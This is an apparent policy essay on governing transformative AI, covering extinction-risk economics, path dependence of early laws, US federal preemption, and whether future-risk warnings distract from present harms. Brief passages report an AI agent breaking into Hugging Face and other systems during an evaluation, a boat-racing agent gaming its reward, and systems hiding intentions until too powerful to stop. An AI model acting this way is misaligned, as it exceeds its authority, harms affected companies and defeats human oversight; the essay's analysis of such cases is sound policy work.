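How soon society should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold over that time, with a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

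This large difference comes from a small change in an assumption that economists cannot settle precisely. Few governments would defend a one in three chance of extinction to their voters, so perhaps logarithmic utility does not describe how people would make such a choice. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would greatly reduce deaths from disease, because they would then be weighing lives against lives instead of lives against wealth. These results do not estimate the actual risk.

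Society might still learn about such a disaster from smaller ones, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the 2026 break-ins. But if a capable system could hide its intentions until it was too powerful to stop, people would learn little about the danger from years of harmless use.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers who want AI policy to follow evidence disagree on similar questions about learning. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues consider how evidence should inform AI policy and how policy could produce more of it. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure from companies, protect outside researchers who examine models, and monitor harm after release.

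In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing, as when tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades while the harm continued. Casper and his coauthors also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies control much of the information and can choose what to publish, and because harms that are measurable and have happened before are easier to study. A legislature that acts only on published evidence would therefore tend to neglect new dangers, even if every study it read were sound.

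They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A government can justify asking a company what its tests found without first proving that AI is dangerous.

The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. The measures also make sense under either economic model, because better tests let people learn before release and better monitoring lets them learn faster from use. Gans himself thinks improving laboratory tests could be a fruitful direction for policy.

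The disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what while the evidence is thin. If a regulator needs strong evidence of harm before it can restrict a model, companies benefit from uncertainty and have less reason to investigate. But requiring companies to give strong evidence of safety before release may delay useful products, because nobody can provide that evidence. A legislature could make the burden of proof depend on the potential harm, so that a company could release a tutoring program and correct its faults later, but would have to test a model's ability to design pathogens before publishing its weights. It could also decide beforehand which test results would justify stricter rules, as Ball did for himself with SB 1047, so that neither side could keep changing the standard.

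## Whether early rules and institutions last

A legislature can act on what it learns from experience only if it can still change its earlier decisions. Supporters of early rules want good ones to shape the AI industry for decades, while people who would rather wait fear that bad ones would last just as long. Both groups expect path dependence, in which early choices are hard to reverse later.

This idea has already influenced AI policy. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars how California should govern AI. Their working group's answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), urges policymakers to act while they still have the chance. It bases this advice largely on historical cases and endorses no particular bill.

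### Four ways an early choice can last

People may keep an early choice because they have invested in it. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data, for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers soon saw the security risk. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. But the network kept growing, and by the time the Morris worm spread through it in 1988, rebuilding it securely would have meant persuading many organizations to replace equipment and software that worked.

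Consumers lose an estimated 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP a year to poor security, or more than $250 billion in the United States even at the low end. The early internet protocols are probably not to blame for all of this, since many thefts begin with a weak password or a gullible user. The protocols' openness also helped the internet spread.

A rule may also last because the people it benefits are organized enough to defend it. After the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, cigarette companies lobbied for a single line on each pack warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". They fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The federal warning took effect in 1966, and the law behind it stopped states from requiring stronger ones. Congress did not make companies mention lung cancer on the pack until 1984. In a 1998 settlement with state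 and territorial governments, the companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years, but by then the weak warning had protected them for decades. Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies may not have the same motives.

Courts can extend an early law beyond its text. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Kenneth Zeran had received death threats after an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed his phone number. He sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts after he complained. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected the company even if it knew about the posts. The judges could have read the law more narrowly, but courts across the country adopted their reading,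 and internet companies built their businesses on it.

A rule can last because other jurisdictions copy it, after which no single legislature can repeal it everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues trace one such pattern to California in 2018; many states have since imposed consent or governance requirements on automated systems that make legally significant decisions about people. New York's law on frontier models resembles California's SB 53, so developers would still have similar duties in New York if California repealed SB 53. Copying can also spread mistakes, although each state that copies a law has a chance to improve it.

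### Evidence from close referendums

Historical cases are a poor guide to how often early choices last, because people remember the ones that lasted. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected better evidence in *Persistence in Policy*, a study of more than 800 state policies that Americans have voted on in close referendums since 1900.

He compared measures that passed by no more than 2.5 percentage points with measures that failed by no more than that. Chance plays a large part in such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If many more of the measures that passed are in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

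A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed, which supporters had passed later, mostly within the first few decades. So for about 40 of every 100 narrow victories, the policy was in force a hundred years later only because it had won the original vote. Advocacy groups had typically assumed that a victory would add about five years to the time a policy was in force. The results were similar across topics, for measures from the left and the right, and for policies with large and small effects.

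Freitas-Groff's best explanation for why policies last is that people stop paying attention. Interest in an issue peaks around the vote, and afterwards few politicians want to reopen it. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds about a policy after living with it, or that policies created their own supporters. Seat belt laws look like an exception. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1984 poll in which 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, and few object now. But if Freitas-Groff is right, policies last more often because people neglect them than because organized beneficiaries like the tobacco companies protect them.

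The results apply only partly to AI law. Persistence was somewhat weaker for issues that got a lot of news coverage, and AI already gets a lot of attention. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Persistence also seemed weaker where politicians could bargain over details. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so a lost vote on a disclosure law may matter less than a lost referendum. Legislators have already postponed several AI laws, including the European Union's duties for high-risk systems and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

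Technology may end a law's effects long before politicians repeal it, as happened with the 1992 home-taping law. Freitas-Groff thinks this often limits a policy's effects more than repeal does, and gives transformative AI as an example of a change that could make a policy irrelevant. A rule about AI could therefore remain law for fifty years but have an effect for only five of them.

Defeats also tended to last, with more than 60 percent of the measures that narrowly lost still not in force a century later. A legislature that rejects an AI bill to wait for better evidence may not return to the subject, even if the evidence arrives.

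### Reactors, cars, leaded gasoline and CFCs

Most nuclear power plants have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009, first printed in 1990) attributes their dominance largely to a head start, although experts considered other designs better. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, so suppliers already had a working design when utilities began to order reactors. Each new plant then gave engineers more experience with light water, which made it harder for another design to catch up.

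Government decisions reinforced this lead. Cheryl Rofer worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in the late 1960s, when its reactor division suddenly closed. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015), she concludes from the public record that the key player was Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission. Shaw's choices about which research to fund helped determine which designs later generations could buy.

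In 1900, American manufacturers made more steam cars and more electric cars than gasoline ones. Gasoline cars could travel farther and refuel quickly, which is probably why they first pulled ahead. Refineries, filling stations and repair shops then made every alternative inconvenient, even after people understood the harm from exhaust. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, but that took decades of battery improvements and a lot of public money.

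Governments did reverse two other early choices. Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Several workers who made the additive died the following year, and some doctors warned that exhaust would slowly poison the public. But the United States didn't start cutting lead until the 1970s, and didn't ban it in fuel for road vehicles until 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980.

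Governments acted faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Countries agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

How much else people had to replace is a better explanation than proof of harm for why governments reversed some choices and not others. Drivers could buy unleaded gasoline at the same stations, and factories could fill refrigerators with a different coolant, but replacing gasoline itself required new cars and a new way to refuel them. Proof of harm doesn't explain the pattern, because governments restricted CFCs before the proof was complete, left lead in gasoline for half a century after the first deaths, and kept gasoline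 cars even though nobody doubted that exhaust was harmful.

It also helped that some companies stood to gain. American carmakers needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, which they began installing in most new cars in 1975 to meet pollution limits. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could sell the substitutes.

By this standard, a single AI model is fairly easy to replace, because a company that uses one over the internet can often switch to a competitor's. Dependence on AI in general would be much harder to reverse. The conventions that AI agents use to identify themselves to one another and exchange instructions might also be much harder to change. Bommasani and colleagues expect AI systems that now work in isolation to start interacting across networks, as computers did when the internet's security problem began. A safety feature would be easier to build into those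 conventions now than after thousands of companies had written software around them.

### Nuclear control and platform immunity

In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. Under this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, other countries would have accepted intrusive inspections, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly and refused to endorse it that December. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how negotiations continued until 1949, when the first Soviet nuclear test effectively ended the chance for a central authority. In 1957, governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

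Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can get broad support in principle. That support was not enough, because the Soviet Union would have had to trust a rival that already had the atomic bomb. This history fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that rivals should make agreements before anyone knows who will win, since the United States was already ahead by 1946.

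Later negotiators had fewer options. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of why the plan failed, appeared as the United States was preparing for a second round of arms talks with the Soviet Union. By then both governments had arsenals and were discussing only how to limit them.

The IAEA, on the other hand, has lasted for almost seventy years and become stronger. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections. After the agency's inspectors failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, many countries agreed to give them more access. Governments built on a weak institution, though they never gave it the control over the great powers' weapons that the Baruch Plan had proposed.

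Parts of the Communications Decency Act had very different fates. The Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down most of that ban in 1997, 16 months after it became law. Section 230 of the same Act is still in force after 30 years. Both Donald Trump and Joe Biden have called for its repeal, but Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking.

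Internet companies have lobbied to keep Section 230, and its critics disagree about how to change it. Many Republicans think platforms remove too many posts, while many Democrats think they remove too few. A law can apparently survive widespread dislike if its opponents can't agree on a replacement. Section 230 wasn't necessarily a mistake, since it also let small websites host discussions without fear of ruinous lawsuits. But its survival suggests that Congress should be careful about giving AI developers similar protection, as in Ball's plan for private certification, because Congress might not be able to take that protection back.

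### Who governs AI in the United States?

The United States is making an early choice about whether Congress or the states will regulate AI developers. In 2025, Republicans in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 to 1.

That December, Trump tried to do something similar by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that he directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June 2026 the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts. Even a successful order might not last, because it can't repeal a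 state law and the next president can revoke it.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan then attempted a compromise. Their June 2026 draft would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI, while still letting states regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal transparency and auditing requirements. A sunset clause would have ended both the freeze and the requirements after three years unless Congress renewed them.

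A temporary freeze could still have lasting effects. For three years, states would have been unable to try out laws on AI development, and companies would have adapted to the federal rules. If Congress then failed to renew the package, those rules would have lapsed and the states would have had to start again with little experience.

In November, Trahan was working on a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would concede much more to the states by displacing only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes.

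Some supporters of preemption had warned that delay would weaken their position. At a discussion in May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep adopting different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Once a state has its own law, members of Congress who vote for preemption may take away protections their constituents already have. Connecticut had passed an AI bill with support from both parties two weeks before Jung spoke, and in November Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

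Events since 2025 fit Jung's argument, because each proposal in Congress has been milder than the last. But preemption's worst defeat came before California passed SB 53, so accumulated laws on frontier models can't explain that vote. Trahan's latest revision also became public after Democrats won both chambers, which would have strengthened her position anyway. More state laws could even make preemption more likely, because companies that must follow many different rules have more reason to lobby for a single one.

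Congress's own organization is also hard to change. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their committees' authority over the subject.

Whether a federal AI law sets a floor or a ceiling may matter more than when Congress passes it. A floor lets states add stricter rules, while a ceiling prevents them from doing so, which is how the weak cigarette warning blocked stronger ones. If the federal law turned out to be too weak, any state could make up for it under a floor, but under a ceiling the whole country would depend on Congress to revisit the subject. A floor would not let states loosen a federal law that turned out to be too strict.

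### Which choices to make early

Good and bad rules both tend to last, so whether to act early or wait depends on how likely the rule is to be good and what happens if nobody revisits it.

Suppose a rule that could stay in force for 50 years would produce either $1 billion in net benefits or $1 billion in net harm each year. In three years, everyone will know which, whether or not the legislature has passed the rule. But the legislature acts on that knowledge only half the time and otherwise leaves things as they are. The table gives the average net benefit over the 50 years.

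| | 60 percent chance that the rule is good | 40 percent chance that the rule is good |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | $19.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Pass a rule that expires after three years unless renewed | $14.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Wait three years, then decide | $14.1 billion | $9.4 billion |

For example, if a permanent rule has a 60 percent chance of being good, it gains an average of $0.2 billion a year for the first three years. After that, there is a 60 percent chance that the rule is good and stays, and a 20 percent chance that it is bad but nobody repeals it, so the average gain is $0.4 billion a year for the next 47 years.

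If the rule is probably good, the legislature should make it permanent, so that it stays in force even if no one revisits it. If the rule is probably bad, an expiry date limits the damage, but waiting is slightly better. A legislature that always acted on what it learned would do almost equally well with any of the three choices. The example leaves out disasters that might happen during the three years, which would favor acting now if the rule could prevent them.

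Most people would think an incident-reporting requirement is probably worthwhile, since it costs companies little and gives legislators evidence for later decisions. A legislature could reasonably make it permanent. The value of a licensing system built around the models of 2026 is more doubtful, so an expiry date would be more useful there.

Governments can also decide early how they will revise their rules. The Montreal Protocol lets countries speed up agreed cuts without ratifying a new treaty, and within five years they had replaced a plan to halve production of the main CFCs with one to end it in rich countries by 1996. Bommasani and colleagues give similar examples from American regulation. Officials re-evaluate pesticides as the science changes, and they constantly revise building codes, which are strict and detailed but have not stopped people from building homes. These examples are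 encouraging, though software that crosses borders is harder to inspect than a building.

Other choices, such as an agreement between the United States and China or safety conventions for AI agents, are worth making early because the opportunity won't last. The history of reactors is also a reason to fund several approaches to AI safety, even if one looks best now, so that a single official's preference does not determine which ones survive.

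Early choices are most dangerous when they weaken the institutions that could correct them. A federal ceiling on state regulation would stop states from making up for a mistake by Congress, and broad immunity from lawsuits would stop courts from doing so. Either could begin as a minor concession in a bill mainly about something else, as Section 230 did.

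## Whether attention to future risks takes attention from present harms

Many people who want lawmakers to put present harms first also think that warnings about future AI draw attention away from those harms. This may be true of only some kinds of attention. A voter can worry about both biased hiring software and human extinction, but a newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a limited budget, and the House of Representatives can vote on only so many bills in a session. Warnings could therefore take press coverage, research money or legislative time away from present harms even if the public remains just as concerned about them.

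### The headline experiments

Public concern is the easiest of these to study. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with a short text under each, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Those in the second rated how likely the harms were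 within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third answered all three questions.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the actual differences. The last column gives the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually consider a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

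| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | first | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | less than 0.01 |
| Capability | third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
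| Impact | third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. This is the only clearly significant result, and it is the opposite of distraction. The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment almost reached significance and is what a critic of the warnings would predict, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The results are therefore somewhat more mixed than the paper's title suggests, though they show no consistent sign of distraction.

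Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention. A participant could give every harm the highest score, but people can't give every harm their full attention. The surveys asked about immediate harms directly, so participants couldn't overlook them, whereas a distracted person in everyday life might never think about biased software. Participants also read only five headlines, which is very different from months of news coverage. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and none of them had to decide what to print, fund or put to a vote.

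The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes herself concluded more cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Which warnings make people act

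People may consider a danger serious and still do nothing about it. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which were the most and least compelling.

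Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and his colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this theme to fail.

Because respondents had to choose between messages, this test is closer to real competition for attention than the headline experiments are. But it produces only a ranking, so it doesn't show how many people would sign a petition. The wording of single messages also affected the results, and one about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real considerably lowered the average for mental health.

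If warnings of extinction persuade so few people to act, they probably don't use up much of the public's energy. AI's present and future harms may have lost more attention to other issues than to each other. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organization, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The exit poll of November 2026 suggests that American voters, at least, have since changed their minds.

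Trippenbach and his colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This strategy could help the victims of present harms, but it could also exploit them. For example, a parent who reads about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot might sign a petition, then find that the resulting bill is about engineered viruses.

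### Press coverage and research money

Concern about AI stories in the press and popular culture predates the extinction warnings of 2023. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with experts who thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract people from the pressing issues of the day. The interviews recorded the experts' opinions and did not measure coverage.

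Google searches offer some indirect evidence. After the extinction warnings received heavy coverage in the spring of 2023, people searched more for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright than in the months before, but less for autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove much, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in almost everything about AI. A statistical analysis that tried to allow for this general interest found that when searches about existential risk went up, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, also went up a little, while searches about copyright went down. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis assumed that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful.

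Trippenbach and his colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots became prominent. A present harm apparently raised public interest in regulation more than the best-known warnings of extinction had. But searches measure what readers are curious about, so they would not show whether an editor had dropped a story about a wrongful arrest to make room for one about extinction.

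Foundations did not cut their grants to groups that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on current harms.

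Foundations often plan grants months in advance, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The figures also do not show how much the groups would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. The effect also depends on where the money for future risks comes from. A donor who funds work on future risks instead of malaria prevention takes nothing away from DAIR, but a university that hires one researcher to study extinction may have no position left for someone who studies discrimination. A few large grants to campaign groups are weak evidence about hiring choices of that kind.

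### Time in Congress

Future risks and present harms are most likely to compete for policymakers' time, because policymakers cannot easily get more of it. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers explained that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. A few days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. But an executive order can cover many subjects at once without waiting for a vote in Congress.

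The House of Representatives is a harder test. Obernolte and Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act in June 2026, then split it up because a single bill might have gone through as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in July the House science committee passed 11 bills with most of the act's contents. The committee's own record, House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, lists ten, and Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026) dates the vote to June 25. None of the bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

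The progress of AI bills in Congress does not suggest that future risks are crowding out present harms, because the bills on catastrophe did not move ahead while the others stalled. The committee's package covered labels for AI-generated content and data centers' use of energy and water, as well as safety measures for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, which has most of the rules on catastrophic risk, went to a different committee and was still waiting for a hearing. The office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, complained that proposals on young people's exposure to AI and on data centers had failed or never been considered, but it blamed Republicans, not people worried about extinction. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children that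 month, some of them about chatbots.

Most of the competition for Congress's attention came from outside AI policy. In September, 107 Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The House instead went home early and planned to return only after the elections, as McDaniel reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a floor vote in December, but on December 1 the House voted 249 to 176 for a different bill, to speed up permits for power plants, pipelines and data centers. Congress also had to agree on government funding, which was due to run out after December 11, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

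These events took place over only a few months, under one majority. The two kinds of AI bill could compete more directly in the new Congress if Democrats set aside time for AI and have to decide how to use it. But more members may also be available to work on AI bills. Lau and colleagues report that over two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

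State legislatures add a great deal of capacity for making AI policy, and a state law on deepfakes doesn't reduce the time Congress has for frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

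### Trading state protections for federal audits

Legislators can also neglect present harms they are fully aware of, by giving up protections against them in exchange for rules about future risks. The June draft proposed such a trade. In exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have faced outside audits twice a year. They would also have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

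Trahan's office named two California laws that the freeze would affect. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942 require watermarks on AI-generated content. DAIR had asked for very similar rules in its reply to the pause letter. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours.

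States could still have enforced their laws on civil rights, labor and privacy, so many protections against present harms would have survived. The conflict with the California laws came from preemption, which the technology industry had wanted for its own reasons, and not from the audits. Trahan's later revision would remove most of that conflict by leaving stronger state laws in place. Keith reports that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, suggested instead that states handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

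### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People who disagree about which risks matter most may still want the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that they support it without agreeing on the reasons, which constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They are most useful when a decision is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

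Stix and Maas identify four areas where people concerned about present harms and people concerned about future risks could support the same policies: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, military uses of AI, disinformation, and technology for monitoring or manipulating citizens. For example, two people could vote for the same limits on surveillance, one because it violates people's privacy now and the other for fear that a future government could use it to impose its values permanently.

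They also warn that public quarrels can lead policymakers to see experts as rival interest groups. In 2003, a dispute between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley helped reduce the debate over nanotechnology to a caricature of two irreconcilable camps. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defenses during the Cold War agreed on specific goals, and their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

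Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. For example, people in both camps can support audits without having decided whether they would accept a freeze on state laws in exchange. An early agreement might also cut short a discussion that would have led both camps to prefer a better policy. And if they agree only that companies should develop AI responsibly, a regulator has nothing specific to enforce.

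Tokson and colleagues make the stronger claim that both kinds of risk call for much the same regulatory system. They want oversight at each stage, from a model's design and training to its deployment and later fine-tuning by companies. Rules on fine-tuning, for instance, could cover both a company that makes a chatbot more manipulative and one that weakens a chatbot's safeguards against helping to build weapons. The authors also expect fear of catastrophe to bring regulation political support and money from people who don't usually care about privacy or discrimination. The message test is a reason to doubt this for the general public, though legislators and donors may respond differently.

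Incident reporting, for example, could help with both present harms and future risks. If a developer has to report that its AI agent entered another company's servers, the victim can limit the damage, and officials learn how well the developer controls its systems. But a law that covers only critical incidents at the largest developers would probably miss a hospital algorithm that underestimates how sick Black patients are. To cover both cases, the law would need to define incidents more broadly, and the office receiving the reports would need enough staff to read them.

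### Has the line between present and future moved?

The break-ins of summer 2026 involved a danger that many people had considered speculative. The OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems in July also entered other outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew where the agent had come from, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off for the evaluation.

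By Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, this was now mostly a near-term problem, because the technology existed, the effects were immediate, investigators could establish much of what had happened, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But the incident doesn't quite fit the usual idea of a present harm. One of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI had not released, and the known victims were technology companies and their customers, not the poorly paid workers and immigrants whom DAIR wanted to protect.

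Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act followed two days later. The FRONTIER Act came from the June draft, so its sponsors began work on it before the breach. The Kill Switch Act might not apply to such a breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the act covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

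AI agents exceeding their authority was once a future risk and is now a documented harm. This is much less true of other dangers. For example, nobody has documented an AI system taking power from a government. People who want lawmakers to concentrate on documented harms now have a reason to include the control of AI agents. These issues still compete for lawmakers' time, since a committee that spends its next hearing on escaped agents can't spend it on wrongful arrests.

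## Whether a law can be written for systems that do not yet exist

A law about transformative AI has to define the systems it covers before anyone has built them. Legislators can seldom define the danger itself in terms that a company or a court could apply, so they choose something easier to measure. Speed limits work this way. Legislators want people to drive safely, but they set a maximum speed because drivers and police can check it, even though some people are safe above the limit and others are dangerous below it.

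In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Winter and Bullock examine what happens when a proxy, or stand-in, used in a rule stops serving the rule's purpose. They borrow the term "misspecification" from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would have to finish the race to score well. The agent scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same bonuses repeatedly.

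Laws written for future technology can cover too much or too little. In 2011, Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars and defined them so broadly that the law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and start again. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covered too little. It banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union planned missiles that would travel around the Earth but come down before completing an orbit.

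American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for AI. In 1991, they covered machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, reaching 85,000 million in 2000, a 436-fold increase. But by the late 1990s, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines would have worked. The government still kept using this measure until 2006. Officials can update an outdated limit, but they need a different rule once what it measures no longer tracks the danger.

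### California's $100 million line

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used training computation and its cost as proxies to decide which models to cover. A model would have been covered only if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computation threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation.

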